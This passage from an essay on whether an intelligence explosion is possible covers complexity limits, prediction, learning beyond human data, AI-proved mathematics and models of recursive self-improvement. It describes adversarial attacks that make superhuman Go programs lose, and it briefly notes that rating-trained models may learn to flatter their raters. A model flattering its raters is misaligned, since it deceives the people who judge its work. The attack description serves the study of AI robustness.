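Practical experience since then mostly supports him. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while encryption remains unbroken. These benefits came without a general solution to NP-hard problems. But Branwen's argument doesn't show that every hard problem has a good approximation, and for some problems even finding a near-optimal answer is NP-hard. Someone who thinks complexity will stop an intelligence explosion needs to identify a problem of this kind that machines would have to solve.

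### Shortcuts fitted to an environment

People face intractable problems too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor worried about the frame problem, or how a mind knows which of its many beliefs to reconsider when something changes. The problem is intractable in general, but people cope with it, presumably without solving it exactly.

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, developed the theory of bounded rationality. It holds that people have limited time, information and computing ability, so they "satisfice", accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Someone selling a house might set a minimum price and take the first offer above it, without estimating the probability of every future offer. Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with one blade for the mind's abilities and the other for the structure of its environment,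 because neither explains behaviour on its own.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has developed this into a theory of simple heuristics. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. Simple rules can also outperform complex ones. *Psychological AI* describes a rule that predicts flu from the most recent data alone and did substantially better than Google Flu Trends, which searched for patterns in huge numbers of internet queries. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 investment models with dividing money equally among the available assets, and found that none of the models was consistently better.

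This happens because a complicated model must estimate many quantities, and with little data it fits chance variation as if it were a pattern. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that a standard optimising model would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to outperform dividing money equally among 25 assets. A more powerful computer wouldn't make up for the lack of data.

This suggests that extra thinking helps little when a situation is uncertain and keeps changing, but it is poor evidence for a ceiling on intelligence. A more intelligent forecaster could also use the simple flu rule, and would know better when to trust it. Shortcuts also don't eliminate intractability, since finding the right one for a new situation can be a hard problem. People have acquired many shortcuts through evolution and experience. If machines can search for them faster, the theory of bounded rationality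 gives no reason to expect machines to be limited to the ones people use.

### The limits of prediction

Another objection assumes that cognition exists largely to make predictions. This is plausible, because an animal that can predict where it will find food or danger can act in time. If that assumption is right, extra intelligence is useful only to the extent that it improves prediction. In chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, that improvement may be very small.

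Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the error in the first measurements is *e*₀, then after *t* days it is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/2).

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some level *E*, which happens after 2 log₂(*E*/*e*₀) days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the useful forecast by 2 log₂(1,000) days, or about 20. Extending it by 40 days requires measurements a million times more accurate.

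In the real atmosphere, better measurements may extend forecasts by less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones, so past a certain point better measurements would hardly extend a forecast. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that starting data ten times more accurate would extend forecasts of daily weather by up to five days, and that the limit for such forecasts was about two weeks. More thought can improve the model of the atmosphere, but it can't replace missing measurements.

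This limit applies to every mind, but only to some predictions. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and engineers can predict whether a bridge will stand. Even in politics and economics, better thinking has brought better forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best participants in a forecasting tournament predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away. Most people's forecasts are evidently well short of whatever limit applies.

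A mind can also act on the world instead of predicting it. Branwen quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A farmer who can't predict next month's frost can build a greenhouse. Some fighter aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, but a computer keeps them steady by correcting small errors many times a second. If the computer can measure and respond quickly, it needs to predict only the next fraction of a second. Control has limits too, since a greenhouse can't protect a whole continent, but a machine that is bad at long-range planning could still respond very well to events as they happen.

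### Trade-offs in human cognition

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig ask why evolution hasn't given people better memories and more attention. They answer that the mind balances competing demands, so improving one ability often weakens another.

Part of their evidence comes from drugs. Stimulants such as Ritalin tend to help people who start with poor attention, but can make those who already concentrate well perform worse. A graph of performance against dose looks like an upside-down U. More focus isn't always better, since a driver who concentrates completely on one car may miss a child stepping into the road. Other trade-offs are between different abilities. A stronger memory can have drawbacks. People with post-traumatic stress disorder suffer because they can't stop remembering. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man, Solomon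 Shereshevsky, who could recall long lists years later but had trouble recognising faces, because he noticed how much they changed from one moment to the next.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had replied to arguments of this kind in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), an essay on human enhancement. They accept that anyone who proposes an improvement should explain why evolution hasn't already made it, and they give three kinds of explanation. Conditions may have changed, so that a brain that needs more energy no longer endangers someone with plenty of food. Evolution may favour different traits from the ones we value, because it selects for leaving more descendants, whether or not that helps science or happiness. Evolution may also have been unable to reach a design, because it works by small changes, each of which has to survive.

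All three explanations apply even more strongly to machines. A computer's designers don't need it to survive childhood or find a mate, and they can replace a whole component at once. They can also separate functions that a brain combines. For example, a machine could keep a complete record of its experience but use a simplified summary for everyday decisions, which would avoid at least some of Shereshevsky's trouble.

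Some trade-offs, however, come from the task, and no designer can remove them. With the same sensor, a smoke detector that catches more fires will also give more false alarms. Any learner has to divide its time between using what already works and trying something new. Neural networks also have a version of the conflict between learning and remembering, because training on a new task can erase an old skill. Engineers can reduce that loss by mixing old examples into the new training, which takes extra computing. Similarly, a better sensor lets a smoke detector catch more fires without giving more false alarms. Trade-offs like these mean that improvement requires more resources, but they don't determine the level at which it has to stop.

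### How close a ceiling might be

A limit on all minds need not be just above the human level. No machine can solve a problem that no algorithm can solve, but this is equally true of people, and it does not show how far they are from the limit. Walsh recognises this, and sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a ceiling and little reason to think that the ceiling must be far above it. He suggests that intelligence may have limits like Dunbar's number, a proposed maximum of 100 to 250 stable relationships in a human social group. But that number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that larger brains raise the limit.

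Hills and Hertwig's work gives the most direct support for a ceiling near the human level. If evolution has already balanced the main demands on the brain, a drug or a small genetic change is unlikely to make healthy people much cleverer without some drawback. This is a reason to doubt one of Vinge's four routes, the biological improvement of the human intellect. It applies much less to computers, which aren't bound by the same balance.

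The limits of prediction also support the idea of a nearby ceiling on what intelligence can achieve, but only in some fields. Weather services already make useful forecasts about ten days ahead, so if two weeks is the maximum, even a superintelligence could add only a few days. A machine far more intelligent than people might do little better than they do where data are scarce or events are chaotic.

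A computational limit would stop an intelligence explosion only if it applied to AI research itself. Complexity theory could help establish such a limit if someone showed that the remaining improvements depend on intractable problems and that human researchers' shortcuts are already nearly as good as possible. Nobody has shown either. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years before programs began to beat the best professionals in 2016, and the professionals then adopted opening moves that their teachers had told them to avoid. Go has fixed rules, unlike AI research, but its history shows that people can study a problem for a long time without coming close to the limit.

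## Can machines that learn from people go beyond them?

The programs that overtook Go professionals were trained with a reliable measure of success, the result of each game. Language models are first trained on human writing, which contains mistakes and omits whatever nobody has discovered. If a model can only reorganise this material, its knowledge might stop growing once it matches humanity's, and an intelligence explosion would need a different kind of machine.

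### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and are not intelligent agents. A market price sums up many facts about production that no buyer needs to know. A large model similarly compresses an enormous body of human text and images into a form that people can search and recombine. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

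On this view, culture needs innovation as well as imitation, and large models only imitate. People and other animals act on a changing world, build theories about it and revise them as evidence comes in. Farrell and colleagues think more data and computing won't give large models these abilities. They accept that an artificial system could have them in principle, since brains do, but in 2025 they judged that all existing systems were very far from having them. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, still called it a category error to see large models as agents in the making.

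This view implies that a model trained on human culture couldn't go beyond that culture on its own. The comparison with print still allows for large effects, and a third co-author, James Evans, also helped write the forecast of an intelligence explosion spread across people and AI agents.

Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in his MIRI reply to Chollet. He argues that no aliens taught human civilisation, so it must have taught itself by something like self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go by playing against itself, and he sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't do the same for reasoning and science. Whether he is right depends largely on whether a learner can get feedback in science as clear as the result of a game.

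### Gopnik's experiments with children

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2024), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gave children aged three to seven, adults and several language models problems that called for a new solution, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but which doesn't help; a teapot with a round base; and something irrelevant, such as a stove. Children chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, adults about 95 per cent, and the models between 8 and 75 per cent. The best models came much closer to people when asked only which object goes with a compass.

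Other experiments by Gopnik's group used a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects on it. Depending on the rule, it takes either one object or two together. Young children worked out the rule by trying out objects, while language models of the time struggled to infer it even from descriptions of what had happened.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, before developers trained language models heavily on problems with checkable answers. The results are therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which require much the same skill as Gopnik's machine, finding a hidden rule by experiment, so a current model would probably do far better at both tasks. Even that would not settle whether machines can go beyond people, because any adult can see that a teapot has a round base, and a model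 that passes the test has only caught up with them.

### Imitation and practice

A language model first learns by imitation. For a text made of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₜ, training adjusts the model to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*w*ₖ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The sum is smallest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in human writing. So if 70 per cent of writers make the same mistake about something, a perfect imitator makes it 70 per cent of the time.

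A model that imitates people can perform better than any of them. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and that each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, and a model that always gives the most common answer will be right just as often. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess (*Transcendence*, 2024). A model trained only on games by players rated 1,000 or below played at a rating of about 1,500 when it chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability. Choosing the most common answer removes mistakes that differ from one person to the next, but not those that most people share.

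Practice can remove those too. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many answers to a problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. In a simple version, training then changes the model's internal settings, *θ*, by an amount proportional to

(*r* − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(answer),

where *r* is the reward for an answer, *r̄* is the average reward over all the attempts, and ∇ log *p* is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, *r̄* is 0.01. Each correct answer then gets a weight of 0.99, and each wrong one a weight of −0.01. The model moves strongly towards whatever worked. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem, as long as the program can recognise a solution.

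Many questions have no program that can check the answers. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers use people's ratings, or a second model that predicts them. A system trained this way can still surpass its raters at producing answers, since people often recognise a good argument that they couldn't have written. But it has no way to learn that all its raters are wrong about something, and it may learn to flatter them. Farrell and colleagues cite these ratings as a sign of how much the models depend on people. The biggest gap in their argument is that their account of training leaves out automatic checking, which developers were already using for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

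Even with a perfect checker, a model that never finds a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. Practice might therefore only make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the original models solved more with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), where much longer training let a model solve some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. Practice can apparently add new abilities, but it has to build them from occasional successes.

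### AlphaGo Zero and its blind spots

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of practice without any human examples. Its neural network looks at a Go position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a prediction of who will win, *v*. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations and arrives at better probabilities, *π*. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, *z*. Apart from a term that keeps the network's settings small, training reduces

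(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*.

The network learns to predict results and to choose immediately the moves it previously found only by searching. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. By the end, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, while the network with search had 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Search produced much better play than the network that learned from it, which explains how the program could keep improving without a human teacher.

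In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reported two training runs, both starting from random moves.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent | The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |
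| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

Five years later, Tony Wang and colleagues found a serious weakness in programs of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learned by playing itself. The attacker plays badly by normal standards, but it gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned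 the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers, described in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games with a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Another used a larger ring to win 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires.

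Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender over nine rounds, each against a new attacker. A fresh attacker with less than 5 per cent as much training as the final defender beat it in 81 per cent of games. A different type of neural network didn't help either. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that makes the same errors as the program will never exploit them. People can easily learn to avoid these traps. A program can therefore play far better than people in ordinary games and worse than them in positions that its practice left out.

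### New mathematics

A program can check a mathematical proof, just as it can score a game of Go. The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. A model can therefore practise proving theorems as AlphaGo Zero practised playing Go, and people can check its proofs without having to trust the model.

AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, but someone already knows the answers to competition problems. A machine must solve an open problem to show that it has found something people had not, and even a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems,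 explained that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. This was useful, and it is what Farrell and colleagues would expect of a cultural technology.

Stronger evidence came in January 2026, when the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less by itself. Nobody could find an earlier solution, though people found similar results with similar methods.

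In September OpenAI announced a much larger result, on the equations engineers use to describe fluid flow. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. An unreleased OpenAI system produced a proof that the speed can grow without limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work on a related set of equations for about 50 hours. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean.

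NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. The institute's rules require a published solution and a wait of at least two years, so the lack of acceptance is little evidence that the proof is wrong.

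It is harder to say how far the system went beyond people. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next of the institute's prize problems to be solved. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had solved a related problem. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) ("OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, but scientists have already found errors in them") reports that the two accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If the denial is true, the system finished in days what experts had been approaching for years, but if the company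 did use Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas, part of the achievement belongs to people.

People have also learned little from the proof so far. It is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his research, said it "is not written for humans". Farrell and colleagues could reply that a result adds little to a culture until someone can understand and build on it. But it would be odd to describe a correct proof that experts can barely follow as a summary of what people already knew.

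On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant, so most of the problems led to no published paper. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this bound, but nobody had proved such a bound for any fixed number below 1.

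OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two related ones. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts because of faults in their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Those 17 papers are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors may be higher, since experts had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the results.

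Many of the proofs also have versions in Lean, which makes a mistake in their reasoning very unlikely. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. OpenAI acknowledges that proofs without a formal version may contain errors. The release is strong evidence that a machine can prove many new theorems, but much weaker evidence for any famous result that lacks a checked formal proof.

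### Where machines have passed the human ceiling

In Go, machines surpassed the best human players years ago in ordinary play, though not in every position. In mathematics, they have begun to find proofs that people had not found, and at a speed no human group could match. These results refute the claim that a system which starts from human text can only rearrange what people know. They don't entirely refute Farrell and colleagues, who could say that practice against a checker turns a large model into the different kind of system they allowed for in principle. Their argument would then hold for pure imitation but no longer describe the most capable models.

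People chose the problems for both of OpenAI's projects, and most came with decades of related human work. Nobody has shown that a machine can invent a theory that changes which questions mathematicians ask, as Évariste Galois did when he studied equations through their symmetries. No program can check whether a question is interesting, so models have to learn this mostly from human judgement.

Experiments can show that a scientific prediction is false, but they are slow. If each experiment took a week and a laboratory could run 1,000 at once, matching AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take about 94 years. A model that already knows the scientific literature should need far fewer trials, and good simulations could replace some of them. The main uncertainty in Yudkowsky's comparison between science and Go is how many fewer trials the model would need. In politics, law or management, the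 results of a decision take years to appear and have many causes, so learning from practice is even harder.

A good test would take place in a field where no program can check the answer. The system would choose its own question and publish a surprising prediction before anyone ran the experiment, and independent laboratories would then test it. Complete records of its training data and exchanges with people would prevent a dispute like the one over Navier–Stokes. If several predictions that specialists had thought unlikely were confirmed, that would show that machines can surpass people in fields without automatic checkers. If models that excel at proofs kept failing such tests, the human ceiling would probably still hold wherever people have to judge the answers.

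## Does each smarter system make the next one easier to build?

A machine could surpass people at research and still struggle to build its own successor. An intelligence explosion requires each gain in ability to bring the next one at least as quickly, over many generations. Sceptics argue that research gets harder as it advances, because the easy discoveries come first and because the slower parts of the work limit overall progress even when other parts speed up.

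### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet argues that science is already a self-improving system. It produces instruments, computers and theories that help scientists do more science, yet he sees only steady progress. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) judged that physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, although the number of scientists had apparently grown about tenfold every fifty years. Computers had become roughly a million times faster since 1960, but he thought algorithms were only a few times better.

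Chollet explained this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each spends 100 units of effort on whichever remaining discoveries add up to the greatest impact. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that impact falls exponentially, so a field needs exponentially growing resources just to advance at a constant rate.

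Chollet's figures don't quite fit an exponential decline, in which each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact. The second researcher achieved 39 per cent of the first's impact, and the third achieved 79 per cent of the second's. The simulation also assumes a fixed pool of discoveries and researchers who know in advance how much effort each discovery will take and how valuable it will be. Chollet accepts that new paradigms open up new discoveries, but he models the paradigms as another pool that is depleted in the same way.

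Chollet then applied the idea to an AI that studies AI. Each discovery adds to the machine's knowledge, which helps it find the next one faster, but each also adds less than the one before. If every discovery is worth half the last, the total can never exceed twice the value of the first. The machine's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress falls towards zero. Chollet allows that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. This concedes a lot, because a temporary explosion might make machines far more capable than people before it ended. He also allows that exponentially growing computing power would let the machine keep up a steady pace or speed up. His model leaves out the possibility that the machine could provide that growth itself, which is what Good's argument is about.

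Chollet's website now cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as support. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize discoveries, and physicists tended to rate those of the early twentieth century above later ones. This is reasonable evidence that, at least in physics, the number of researchers grew greatly without a matching increase in great discoveries.

In his 2017 essay, Chollet gave bottlenecks as the main reason that self-improvement is limited. He makes the same point in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he says that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. As science accumulates knowledge, for example, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. He observed that feedback loops are common, but that something eventually limits each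 one. For example, robots help make better robots, empires use conquered resources to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits.

In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time because people keep finding ways round bottlenecks. That growth refutes Chollet's claim that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. But an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double, and much of the growth came from having more people and machines, so it doesn't show that discoveries get easier.

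Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady pace. He attributes this to human bureaucracies and would not expect a single unified machine to be held back in the same way, but he offers no evidence that bureaucracies are the cause. His better argument is that feedback loops run at very different speeds. For example, a nuclear weapon and an investment fund both contain positive feedback, but we can't judge the danger of the weapon from the behaviour of the fund.

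Yudkowsky also rejects Chollet's claim that brains were never an important bottleneck in AI design. Tools improved throughout the history Chollet describes, but researchers' brains stayed the same, so this history can't show what better brains would do. Yudkowsky guesses that processors a thousand times faster would speed up AI research by at most a factor of five, a tenth of the gain he expects from researchers who think a thousand times faster. If these guesses are even roughly right, human thought is a more important bottleneck than processor speed, though other delays would still cancel out most of the benefit of faster thinking.

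### Being clever and making something cleverer

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a simpler difficulty in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. A very bright person doesn't know how to make a brighter one. Exceptionally intelligent people have always existed, but none has found a way to raise their own intelligence far above its natural level. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that Chiang thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more closely we examine its assumptions. De Vries's *Until Its Time Comes* reports that he does accept a kind of recursive self-improvement, but in civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals.

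The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because nobody has been able to experiment freely on a human brain. An engineer can copy an AI system, change the copy, test it and discard it if it is worse, and a machine could do the same. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky adds that evolution did not specialise people for building AI, but designers could specialise a machine for programming.

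However, having access to a system doesn't mean understanding it. Developers can inspect every number inside a neural network but can't work out from those numbers how to make it more intelligent. They improve networks largely by trying changes and seeing what happens. An AI doing this research might have to work the same way, and its progress would then depend on how many experiments it could run and how long each one took.

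To keep improving, a system that works on itself also has to find new methods of improvement. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Programmers can apply it to its own code to make it run faster too, but repeating the process usually gains nothing more, because the faster compiler follows the same rules as the slower one.

Walsh considers this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. By 2015, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and objects, but this did not make them any better at improving neural networks, and people still did that work. People also improve their own general ability slowly. Average performance on IQ tests rose gradually over the twentieth century, but raising an individual's score is about as hard now as it was a hundred years ago.

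Walsh's example was fair at the time, because a speech recogniser can't write code, but current models can. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several ways AI has already helped to improve AI. In 2016 researchers used it to find better methods for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. By 2026 AI was writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Ord describes these as minor examples of partial automation, but they show that machines can learn to improve AI, so the gap Walsh describes is not permanent. It is still uncertain how much better each generation becomes at this task.

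Walsh also asks why runaway improvement should begin at the human level. Defenders sometimes answer that only humans are clever enough to design new minds, but they are assuming what they need to show, that humans can design a mind good enough to start an explosion. Even a machine more intelligent than any person might fall short of the level needed, if there is one.

### Discoveries that get harder to find

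Thorstad offers more evidence for diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than 40 to less than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in yields slowed by 15 per cent. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the chip industry expanded its research enormously. By the end of that period, each unit of research effort achieved about an eighteenth as much as at the beginning.

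He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers. Machines may be better at remembering a large body of knowledge, but they would still make the easy discoveries first. Even a small loss of productivity in each round would become large over many rounds.

But falling productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. At the Moore's law rate of doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose only 18-fold. If chips had been doing the research, and their output had grown in step with their transistors, the supply of effort would have grown more than 100,000 times as much as the need for it.

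Computers could not do the research in that period, but better chips require more than ideas. Thorstad points out that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, that dense circuits overheat, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom. Chip production also requires mined materials and electricity, and a problem at any of these steps could delay the rest. These physical limits are a stronger objection to explosive improvement in chips than the falling productivity of research is. They apply less directly to software, where a new idea can spread without a new factory.

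Thorstad also warns against extrapolating a steeply rising curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has slowed. Thorstad compares this to a model by Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

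Bostrom's own account gives a useful way to state the dispute. He takes the speed of improvement to be

optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a further unit of improvement takes. As machines take over the research, both quantities can rise. Thorstad has good evidence that recalcitrance usually rises. An explosion can still happen if optimisation power rises faster.

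### Naam's calculation

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam tried to work out which of the two would win, in a pair of 2014 posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He told Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* that people could create superhuman machines in principle, but that this was much harder and further off than enthusiasts believed.

Naam's argument begins with problems whose difficulty rises faster than their size. Chemists had trillions of times more computing power per dollar in 2014 than in the 1950s, but still found it hard to simulate molecules. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's calculation that, if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

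We can reconstruct the figure as follows. Let a designer of intelligence *I* be able to do an amount *I* of design work, and let a mind of intelligence *J* require *J*² of work. The best mind the designer can build then has

*J* = √*I*.

If *I* is 2, *J* is about 1.41, or 70 per cent of 2. But under the same rule, the original team, with an intelligence of 1, could build only a mind of intelligence 1, so it could never have built the machine of intelligence 2 that the example starts with.

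Naam's second post avoids this problem. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had drawn graphs on the assumption that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. With difficulty still rising as the square, the rule becomes

*J* = 2√*I*.

The first machine has an intelligence of 2, the second 2.83, the third 3.36 and the fourth 3.67. Every machine is better than its designer, contrary to the 70 per cent figure, but the gains shrink and the series approaches 4. A machine at level 4 could only build another at the same level, because 2√4 is 4.

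If difficulty rises with some other power of intelligence, *p*, the rule is *J* = 2*I*^(1/*p*). The table shows what happens for several values.

| Power *p* | First four machines | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | no limit, steady doubling |
| 0.9 | 2, 4.32, 10.2, 26.3 | no limit, ever larger multiples |

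Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, and the table supports this whenever *p* is above 1. But it also shows that growth can level off and still transform the world. At a power of 1.1, intelligence levels off only at 2,048 times that of the original designers, and growth over the first few machines looks much like an explosion. The limit also depends on how good the first machine is. If people could build a mind of intelligence 3, intelligence would level off at 9 instead of 4 at a power of 2.

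The calculation also holds resources fixed. Baumbart's graphs leave out new hardware from elsewhere, and Branwen objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an able machine could obtain more computing power. Naam could answer that more computing power helps only a little if the difficulty rises steeply. More seriously, nobody knows the value of *p*. Naam's examples come from chemistry and similar fields, and don't directly measure how hard it is to design a mind. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, disagrees with him about how near the singularity is, but compares the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities.

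### The growth equation

Naam counted generations and said nothing about how long each one takes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses an equation that economists use for growth over time. If *A* is the capability of AI, then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ,

where the left-hand side is the speed at which capability grows, *k* is a constant, and *r* describes how strongly present capability speeds up further growth. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of growth, and growth is exponential. If *r* is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If it is more than 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date.

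Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. When *r* is ½, capability after ten years is 36. When *r* is 1, it is about 22,000. When *r* is 2, capability after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after one year. Hardly anyone believes real capability would become infinite. Ord treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop being accurate before then, though it might describe a very large increase first.

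Economists have also worked out where *r* might come from. Let *A* measure the efficiency of AI software, so that a company with computing power *C* has an amount *CA* of AI research labour. Then

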